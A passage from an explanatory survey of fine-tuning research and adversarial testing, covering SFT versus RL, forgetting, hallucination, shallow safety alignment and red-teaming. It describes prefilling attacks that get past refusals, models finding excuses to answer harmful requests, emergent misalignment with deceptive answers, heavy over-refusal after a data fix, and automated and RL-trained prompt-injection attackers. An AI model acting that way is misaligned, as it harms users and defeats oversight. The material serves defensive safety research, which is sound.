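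In the Baseten results, adding new examples worked better than repeating old ones. When the total number of examples processed was the same, training on 10,000 different examples gave a validation loss 16% lower on average than training on 5,000 for twice as many epochs. Even with 15,000 examples, the best number of epochs stayed at about two.

The team also has to choose a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in a run. Validation loss is the easiest measure to compute. O'Neill and colleagues compared it with automated grades of 220 fine-tuned models on the customers' tasks. Among runs with the same model, dataset and update method, models with a lower loss generally got better grades, with rank correlations from −0.88 to −0.38. Loss was a poor way to compare model families. On some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of the same size but got worse grades.

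Validation loss was also a poor guide to the number of epochs. It was lowest at about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while grades on the trained task held steady or improved up to eight. OpenAI had seen the same pattern when it trained InstructGPT for 16 epochs. But the Baseten team also found that the extra epochs lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions on other subjects. One Qwen3 8B model trained on customer support scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. A team that looked only at the support task could have picked the later checkpoint without noticing the drop. It is safer to use validation loss to compare runs of the same kind, then test the best few on both the trained task and an unrelated one. The grades may also be too high, since the training examples had been revised until they passed the same judge.

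### Giving tokens unequal weight

The SFT formula counts every answer token equally, but some tokens affect the weights more than others. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. If the recorded token has probability $p$, the gradient pushes its score up with a strength of $1-p$, so less probable tokens get a stronger push. In the Canberra example, the strengths are 0.5 for the name, 0.8 for the full stop and 0.2 for the end marker. The stronger push is useful if the model needs to learn the improbable token, but if that token only reflects the writer's phrasing, most of the push goes towards copying a habit.

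Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that this is one reason why models trained by SFT often do worse than RL-trained ones on new problems. They rewrite the SFT gradient as an RL gradient in which only an exact copy of the recorded answer earns a reward, and in which a factor of $1/p$ inflates the reward when the answer is improbable. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the factor by multiplying each token's loss by its probability:

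$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}[p_t]\,\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the recorded token, and $\text{sg}$ means that training treats the multiplier as a fixed number. The push becomes $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25, 0.16 and 0.16 in the example, so the full stop no longer dominates.

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.25% on five maths tests before training, 23.62% after SFT and 37.15% after DFT. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, SFT lowered its score from 6.68% to 2.48%, while DFT raised it to 8.56%. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, averaging 6.33% after SFT and 11.02% after DFT. DFT was worse than SFT at teaching facts. On factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. This makes sense because a model gives low probability to a fact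 it doesn't know, and DFT reduces how much the model learns from that fact.

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault in DFT, which takes its multipliers from the model being trained. Tokens that start out probable get more weight, which makes them more probable and raises their weight again. In a DFT run on medical questions, the probabilities of the initially likely tokens rose close to one, and those of the least likely fell towards zero. Taking the multipliers from a frozen copy of the starting model prevents this feedback and gave better results.

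A frozen copy still can't show whether an improbable token is a quirk of wording or the point of the lesson. Gu and colleagues try to separate the two with CIG-SFT, which measures how much the question helps to predict each token. A frozen model computes the token's probability with the question, $p_0$, and without it, $p_0^-$. The token's score is

$$c_t = \frac{\log p_0 - \log p_0^-}{-\log p_0^-}$$

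with values below zero set to zero. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.5 with the question and 0.001 without it, its score is 0.90. If the full stop is equally likely either way, it scores zero and the model learns nothing from it. The training weight combines this score with the token's current probability, which keeps any single update from moving the model too far.

On six maths tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 19.7% with SFT, 31.7% with DFT and 38.5% with CIG-SFT. In a separate comparison, CIG-SFT beat SFT at all five learning rates, so a badly tuned baseline probably doesn't explain the gain. The gain was much smaller for code, where a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% after SFT and 35.4% after CIG-SFT. The biggest gains so far are for small models already specialised in maths, where much of what fine-tuning does is bring out skills they already have.

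### What changes inside the model

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, studied how SFT changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. He trained all the weights of four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school maths, refusing harmful requests, or calling tools. He then ran the original and the trained copies on the same held-out text and compared their activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

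The raw activations hardly changed, with similarity at 0.96 or above in all three layers Chopra checked. He then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a few active features from a large dictionary. People can roughly describe many of these features, for example as "programming syntax". The features changed much more than the raw activations, especially deep in the model. After training on the sentence task, feature similarity was 0.87 in layer 7, 0.83 in layer 13 and only 0.56 in layer 22 of 26. The method may account for part of this difference, since each feature switches on at a threshold that a small shift in the activation can cross.

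In layer 22, features related to code were the largest group among those that switched on or off after training, making up five of 20 for school maths and four of 10 for the sentence task, although neither task involves programming. Chopra concludes that SFT is less precise than the raw activations suggest. The evidence is weak, however, because the groups are small and another language model sorted the features into categories.

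He also reports that refusal training acts unusually early in the model, with 30 switched features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But his procedure lists ten features for each direction in which the activations changed unusually, so these counts represent three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. By the similarity measure, refusal training, like the other tasks, changed layer 22 more than layer 7. Gemma 3 1B had also already been instruction-tuned, so the results describe what further SFT does to one small assistant. The change from a base model to an assistant may look different.

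## What the model learns from examples, and what it gets wrong

Demonstrations cover only a small share of the requests a released model will receive. To see how well SFT generalizes compared with RL, researchers train models with each method on one version of a task and test them on another. They also look for side effects of SFT, such as lost skills, false statements and weaker refusals.

### How far imitation carries

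*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of SFT and RL. It uses two tasks. In a card game, the model combines the values of four cards to make 24. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through a city. The researchers first trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using equal compute. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and the model moved by compass directions such as "northeast". In the tests, the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the model had to answer with turns such as "left" and "right". The prompt always included the rules. Other tests kept the training rules and changed only the images.

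| Change after training | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New directions, places as text (per step) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New directions, places as images (per step) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
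| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

More SFT lowered every score, and RL raised them all. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably overstates how much navigation skill the model lost, because SFT tied that skill to one form of answer. A model that still answers "northeast" when only turns are accepted gets the step wrong even if it has identified the correct direction.

RL also had help in this experiment from a checking program that reported what was wrong with each attempt and let the model try again. RL raised the score under the new card values by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points when it had one. Without the first round of SFT, every RL run failed because the checker couldn't find a solution in the base model's rambling answers. RL also couldn't restore performance under new rules once too much SFT had made the model overfit to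 the old ones.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that whether SFT generalises depends on how long training lasts, what the data contains and how capable the base model is. They trained the base version of Qwen3 14B on 20,480 maths problems, each with a long chain of reasoning and a correct final answer. After one epoch, maths scores had risen a lot, while scores on other subjects had risen little or fallen, which matched earlier reports that SFT doesn't generalise. When the researchers continued training for eight epochs, most of the other scores recovered and passed the base model's. Early in training the model wrote very long answers that kept exploring dead ends, but its answers later became shorter and more accurate.

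The next table shows the same model's scores after eight epochs of training on different sets of about 20,000 examples. MATH500 tests maths, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science and IFEval tests instruction-following.

| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
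| Maths with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| The same problems with short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| A number game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

In the number game, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. This teaches almost no science or programming, yet the model's scores in both rose. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model picked up general procedures, such as checking a result and going back when an approach fails. Training on the short human solutions lowered all four scores, so a researcher who used only that dataset could easily blame SFT for a fault in the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, and filters the SFT examples to try to close the gap in generalization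 between SFT and RL for models that read images.

Repeating examples also helped. With the number of updates fixed at 640, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. New examples had worked better than repeated ones in the Baseten tests, but those tests measured validation loss on customers' tasks. Long reasoning seems to be harder to learn in one pass, and small models may not learn it at all. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained little or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long.

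Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter base model by RL on the same problems, with the same number of updates. The SFT model scored higher on all five reasoning tests. It had the advantage of copying a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning, while the RL model had to find its own solutions, and the two runs used different amounts of compute. The result rules out the idea that SFT always generalises worse, but it doesn't show that SFT is better in general.

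The evidence still supports a narrower version of the first claim, that SFT on answers in one fixed form can make a model worse at the same task under new rules, in a setting where RL makes it better. Chu and colleagues' demonstrations lacked long reasoning, and Ren and colleagues tested new subjects instead of new rules, so longer reasoning in the demonstrations might have prevented the collapse in the navigation task.

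### Combining SFT and RL

Several teams have combined SFT and RL in one stage, for example by adding expert solutions to the model's own attempts during RL. They reported better results than the standard SFT-then-RL order. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs had weakened the SFT models in many of these comparisons. Training software often splits a batch into pieces to save memory. One bug passed only the first piece's gradient to the optimiser. Another gave every piece equal weight, even when some contained many more answer tokens than others. Fixing both raised the SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0.

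With working software, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on six maths tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with a reported 53.2 for SRFT, the best mixed method. On Llama 3.1 8B, which saw less maths in pretraining, SFT followed by RL beat mixed training by 43.7 to 21.5. SRFT still led on three tests outside maths, by 62.5 to 59.9. SFT alone averaged 52.4 on those tests, so the RL stage helped there too.

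### Forgetting earlier skills

A model can lose old skills while learning a new one, as one of the Baseten models did when it trained too long on customer support.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared forgetting under SFT and RL. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, then retested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As the new skill improved, the benchmark scores stayed almost level with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was maths.

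The researchers explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ is the model after it. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. Suppose the original model answers a question half the time with "Canberra" and half the time with "The capital is Canberra". If the demonstrations use only the short form, SFT might move the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, a divergence of 0.51. A reward for naming the right city is the same for both forms, so RL with that reward doesn't favor either one.

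Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small network that sorts pictures of digits into odd and even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even picture, so many different sets of labels were equally right. The divergence predicted forgetting much better ($R^2 = 0.96$) than the size of the weight changes did (0.58 at best). The researchers then used SFT to train the network on the correct labels closest to its existing answers, and it forgot even less than it did under RL. So SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL, provided the demonstrations are close to what the model would have produced anyway.

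The relationship was weaker in the language models ($R^2 = 0.71$), and 3 billion parameters is small by current standards. But another test supports the explanation. A form of RL that learned only from the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as ordinary RL, while a preference method that used recorded right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Learning from the model's own answers helped preserve old skills, and penalizing wrong answers made little difference.

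To catch forgetting, a team has to rerun tests of skills that the new data doesn't cover. Nobody can test every old skill, so the divergence is a useful extra warning sign. A team can track it during training using only prompts from the new task.

### Inventing facts

Demonstrations often contain facts that the base model never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training on such facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (A hallucination is a fluent false statement.) They first sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, then took the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers to each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares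 of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy dropped once it had learned them. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at its best checkpoint and 25.8% after 50 epochs. On questions the original model had always answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. With a natural mix of known and unknown facts, the overall score fell only from 43.5% to 41.8%. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Training on facts the model sometimes got wrong gave a better score, 43.6%, than training only on the facts it knew best.

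In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tracked its accuracy on other facts it had known before this training. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

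One possible cause is that SFT teaches the model to answer whether or not it has learned the answer. Another is that new facts overwrite old ones stored in a similar way. To test these explanations, the researchers taught the model made-up facts about places. When the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random strings of characters, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A general habit of guessing should have caused mistakes in both cases, so the result supports the overwriting explanation.

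They tested self-distillation as a remedy. They saved a copy of the model after one epoch on known facts, then added a penalty to the loss whenever the model's probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model still learned the new facts, and its accuracy on old ones fell by only about 2 points. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7.

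A habit of guessing does seem to matter when a model gives false answers about things it never knew, which overwriting can't explain. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in 3,468 conversations into separate claims. They asked the base model, Qwen3 4B, five questions about each factual claim. If it couldn't recall a claim consistently, they had another model rewrite the answer without it. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 36.0% of the claims in the biographies after SFT on the original answers, and 56.2% after SFT on the rewritten ones.

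The improvement had a drawback, because the model became more cautious without becoming more knowledgeable. The second model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, while the first refused only 4, and the total number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

A further experiment suggests where the caution comes from. The researchers made three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but varied the share of known claims in the other answers. The trained model refused 214 biographies when all the claims were known, 13 when half were, and 4 when none were. The refusals seem to have taught the model to decline when it lacked knowledge, but only if the other answers stayed within what it knew. The sets also differed in the number of claims per answer, which may account for part of the effect.

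The two kinds of error need separate checks. A team can find overwritten facts by collecting questions that the base model answers reliably, keeping them out of training, and asking them again at each checkpoint. It can find guessing by asking about things that don't exist. When Becker and colleagues asked about invented concepts, the ordinary SFT model refused 43.9% of the questions and the model trained on rewritten answers refused 66.3%. That second model also refused more genuine questions, so a test for guessing has to include genuine questions too.

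### Safety in the first few words

Safety training can succeed on ordinary tests by changing little more than how a model begins its answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Given the same requests, the base model produced harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because the base model had already learned in pretraining how such a sentence normally continues.

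The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product with one factor per token:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\prod_{t>1}\pi(h_t\mid x,h_{<t})$$

If training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, even if the probabilities of the later tokens stay the same. But some software lets a user write the opening of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. If an attacker supplies the opening, the first token's probability no longer matters. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

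Ordinary demonstrations don't teach a model to stop once it has started a harmful answer, because nobody writes demonstrations that start to comply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't help much either, because once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

Qi and colleagues therefore built the missing demonstrations from 256 harmful requests. Half the time, they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed these demonstrations with ordinary requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers. After training, the five-token attack succeeded 2.8% of the time and the 40-token attack 4.5%. The model's win rate on general requests fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

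The problem persists in newer models. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues supplied longer openings to several models in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026). The attack succeeded 90.1% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, 85.9% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 96.1% on Qwen3 8B. They argue that safety training produces its strongest gradients at the first tokens of an answer, since these affect everything that follows, and that later positions keep many of the base model's preferences.

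To test the second part of this argument, the researchers ran the base model alongside the trained Llama 3.1 8B and penalised every token to which the base model gave a higher probability than the trained model did. This cut the success rate of a four-token opening from 47.5% to 0.2%. The result supports the idea that the base model's tendencies persist later in the answer, but it doesn't show that weak gradients are the reason. When the researchers built a similar penalty into training, the success rate fell to 16.4% on Qwen3 8B but only to 44.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

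The order of the training data can also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that presents the data in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO did.

An ordinary safety test will miss this fault because it lets the model choose how to begin its answer. Evaluators need to start some answers with a harmful opening and see whether the model recovers. They can also compare the trained and base models token by token on harmful answers. If the two differ only at the start, the safety training is shallow.

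### Losing safety through harmless training

Companies often fine-tune a released model for their own task. This can weaken the model's refusals even if the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on summaries of conversations, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the share to 15.4%, and training it on school maths raised it to only 3.3%. For Gemma 1.1 7B, the share hardly changed after fine-tuning on any of the three tasks.

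Shallow safety training may explain part of this. The new demonstrations start by answering the request, so training on them works against the few opening words on which refusals depend. Qi and colleagues tested a loss that resists changes to the first five tokens of an answer and barely constrains the rest. With this loss, the model answered 3.2% of harmful requests after the summary training, and its summaries were nearly as good as before. The constraint hurt performance more on school maths, where accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary SFT.

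Bach and colleagues found similar losses of safety in later models after a single epoch of LoRA training on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 25.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from zero to 24.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Training on long reasoning can also make models more likely to answer harmful requests. In the maths experiments by Ren and colleagues, this effect was much stronger after training on solutions with long reasoning than after training on the same solutions without it. The models' answers often began with a warning, then gave an excuse for complying, such as that the purpose was educational. A program found such excuses in 67.3% of answers after training with long reasoning, 31.0% after training without it, and 6.3% for the base model. The habit of looking for ways around obstacles helps with maths, but it also led the models to find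 ways around refusing.

Other training objectives might preserve safety better than SFT. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train models on harmless data with six objectives, including SFT, and tested them with five kinds of jailbreak. After small amounts of training, the models were about equally vulnerable. With 200,000 tokens or more, the researchers report that attacks succeeded more often against models trained with SFT or DPO than against those trained with the other four objectives. Attacks succeeded least often with ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss. After 800,000 tokens of school maths, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO, but the model solved only 60.0% of the maths problems. With inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, attacks succeeded 9.3%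 of the time and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

These differences are less certain than they look, because the success rates for most objectives have overlapping margins of error when averaged over all amounts of training. On school maths, SFT averaged 8.5%, lower than the 11.5% for a method that penalises KL divergence from the original model. ORPO and DPO also used pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which SFT did not, so ORPO's advantage over SFT may come from the extra safety data.

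A company that fine-tunes a model should repeat the safety tests after every round of training, whatever the data contains, because a good score on the new task doesn't show whether the model has become less safe.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

Training a model on bad examples in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful, deceptive or anti-human answers on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Researchers later found that even a small share of bad examples can make a model noticeably less truthful.

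A likely explanation is that any change that makes the recorded answers more probable lowers the SFT loss. A model can fit examples of insecure code by learning a particular coding habit or by becoming more careless or hostile in general, and nothing in a set of coding examples penalises the general change. Inoculation prompting is meant to make that change unnecessary. If the training prompt openly asks for insecure code, the model can learn to write it when asked, and training puts less pressure on its behaviour elsewhere to change.

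Milder shifts can occur without any bad examples. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave their models a questionnaire with statements expressing manipulative, callous and self-important attitudes. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of harmless data, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed with these statements clearly more often. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no significant change.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Developers therefore have to screen the data and also question the trained model about subjects far from it. For instance, they should ask a model trained on code about personal advice, honesty and its attitude to people.

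## Finding inputs that make the model fail

Adversarial training requires inputs on which the model fails. Developers get them from people, records of real attacks, and programs that search for weaknesses. The choice of source matters because failures that nobody finds are left out of the training data.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Searching for failures requires a rule for recognising them, and for prompt injection a program can often apply that rule. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents, a program checks the environment after each run to see whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

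A jailbreak rarely leaves such a clear trace, so another model usually judges the answer. The jailbreak survey *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the answer fulfils the intent of the original harmful request. The judge sees that request instead of the attacker's reworded version, because the rewording may hide the intent.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, combined the two methods for a public contest. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model checked whether the agent's reply kept the user from noticing.

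The developer normally decides what the model should withhold, and hired workers or a judging model apply that decision. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that researchers know far too little about this work, including the values and assumptions behind it. Mistakes at this stage carry over into training. For example, if a judge marks a good answer to a harmless request as a failure, the model learns to refuse such requests.

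### Sources of adversarial inputs

| Source | Cost | Realism | Access needed | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People paid to attack | Wages, for minutes or hours per success | High | A user's access | Anything outside their favourite tricks |
| Public contests | Prizes and running costs; low per success | Fairly high, though entrants may know more than a real attacker | A copy of the product that entrants can attack safely | Whatever a few skilled entrants ignore |
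| Logs of real attacks | Cheap to collect, slow to sort | Highest | A product in use, and permission to use its data | Attacks that nobody has tried or noticed |
| A model prompted to attack | Very low | Moderate | A user's access | Anything outside that model's usual style |
| Search that rewrites failed attempts | Many runs of the target | Moderate | Repeated attempts, with the result of each | Techniques far from the starting attempt |
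| Optimisation with gradients | Heavy computing for each input | Often low, since the text may be meaningless | The weights of the target or a similar model | Fluent, persuasive text |
| An attacker trained by RL | High for training, low afterwards | Moderate | Many attempts and a success signal | Anything outside the few techniques it learned |

### Redwood's injury experiment

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ran the first careful trial of repeatedly attacking and retraining a model to make it very reliable. Its system continued stories and was never supposed to describe an injury. The group's first goal, described in *Redwood Research's current project*, was a filter that would leave nobody able to find a story opening with a noticeable chance of leading to an injury. Surge AI, which supplied some of the workers, put the target at 99.999% reliability.

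*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes a system in which one model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimates the chance that the new sentence describes an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another. Only the classifier received adversarial training.

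The researchers chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them, but they still needed a precise definition. A snippet, which was three sentences plus a continuation, counted as injurious if its last sentence introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an earlier one was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted. On the final tests, two labellers disagreed about 0.4% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones, which suggests that many attacks were borderline cases under the definition.

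The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets. Redwood then attacked and retrained it in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote snippets that they considered injurious but that the classifier scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still passed as safe. This added 12,514 examples.
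- Contractors rewrote injurious snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

Other workers labelled the results and judged only 62% of the tool-assisted training examples injurious. Without this check, many harmless snippets would have been labelled injurious in the data. The researchers kept the amount of data the same for each classifier by removing one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so any gain came from the kind of data.

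Contractors then attacked the first and last classifiers again. The table gives the average time they needed to find a new failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The final classifier caught most attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Attacks that got past it also tended to get past the earlier versions, so its remaining failures were mostly old ones. Performance on ordinary stories did not change, with the first and last classifiers each missing 2 of 2,447 injuries in a test of about 100,000 snippets. They missed so few because the threshold was very strict, which also led them to reject about a quarter of harmless sentences. The system could write another sentence when one was rejected,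 and raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

Doubling the attack time fell far short of the original goal, since a contractor with the tool could still find a failure in under half an hour. The final classifier's failures were less blatant on average, but Ziegler and colleagues could themselves write openly violent examples that it missed. After publication, one researcher found such an example in about 40 minutes. The team later said its first announcement had been too positive.

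The researchers blamed much of the shortfall on how they had collected the data. They had told contractors to lower the score while keeping an injury in the snippet, so contractors wrote borderline cases, and the data contained few blatant ones. Many contractors also reused simple tricks, which kept working because the team updated the target classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries. It also had only 304 million parameters, and in a follow-up test it fitted the adversarial examples poorly. For these reasons, the team didn't treat the result as strong evidence against adversarial training.

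### Contests and real attacks

People hired to attack a model can understand what a product is for and think of failures that no program would look for, but the work is slow and can be distressing. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* compares this work with content moderation and calls for research on its psychological effects.

Public contests bring in more people and pay only for results. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They produced 8,648 successful attacks for $40,000 in prizes, or less than $5 each, not counting the cost of running the contest. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full data to the British and American government AI institutes.

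A few skilled people strongly influenced the contest results. When an attack worked on one model, they could reuse it against others. A contest can therefore produce thousands of examples based on far fewer ideas.

Gray Swan, the company behind the contest, began a larger one in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists the sponsors as Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The company also runs private contests for AI labs, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards. The best performer in the company's original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, but Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do red teaming, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

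Developers can learn what real attackers do from logs and incident reports. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of how people construct prompt injections, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, about one per 100,000 addresses. The study also examines 13 attacks disclosed between 2024 and 2026. Many of them relied mainly on how the attacker delivered the injection, such as by hiding text in a part of a page that people don't see. A training set that varies only the wording of injections would miss these delivery methods.

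### Programs that attack

The simplest automatic method is to give a language model a goal and ask it to write the attack. The attacking model can favor particular strategies. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 attacked GPT-5.1 without human guidance and settled on appeals to institutional authority, such as company policies and technical documentation. Attacks developed this way also worked on other models, so a developer can collect them on one model and try them on another. Indirect injections succeeded 60.0% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 35.9% on GPT-5.4.

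A program can also revise an attack after each failure. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested this on the AgentDojo benchmark against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model. A standard template achieved the attacker's goal in 10.4% of scenarios on the first attempt. One model then diagnosed each failure, and another rewrote the attack. With up to 601 attempts per scenario, the share rose to 68.2%. But about 99% of the successful attacks kept a technique from the original template, so the search mostly explored variations on that template.

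Developers with access to a model's weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make it fail. A gradient attack changes the text to make a chosen failure more likely and, unlike SFT, keeps the weights fixed. Redwood's tool made more limited use of gradients, showing contractors which words mattered. Xu and colleagues rate nine attacks that use gradients, output probabilities or similar signals. Six of the nine produce fewer than ten variants for a given goal, while all six attacks that use a language model to write the text produce more than 100.

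RL trains a model to become a better attacker. Let $u$ be the user's request, $d$ the document the target reads, $p$ the text the attacker plants in it, and $g$ the attacker's goal. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi}\left[r\big(M(u,\,d\oplus p),\,g\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the attacking model, $M$ is the target, and $d\oplus p$ is the document with the planted text. In *PISmith* (2026), the reward $r$ is 1 if the target carries out the attacker's goal and 0 otherwise. The attacker needs to see only the target's output.

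RL needs some successes to reinforce, so *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trains the attacker on progressively harder targets. That way, it already succeeds occasionally when it moves to the next one. Training also requires running the target many times. *Learning to Inject* (2026) allows 260 runs for each pair of user task and attack goal.

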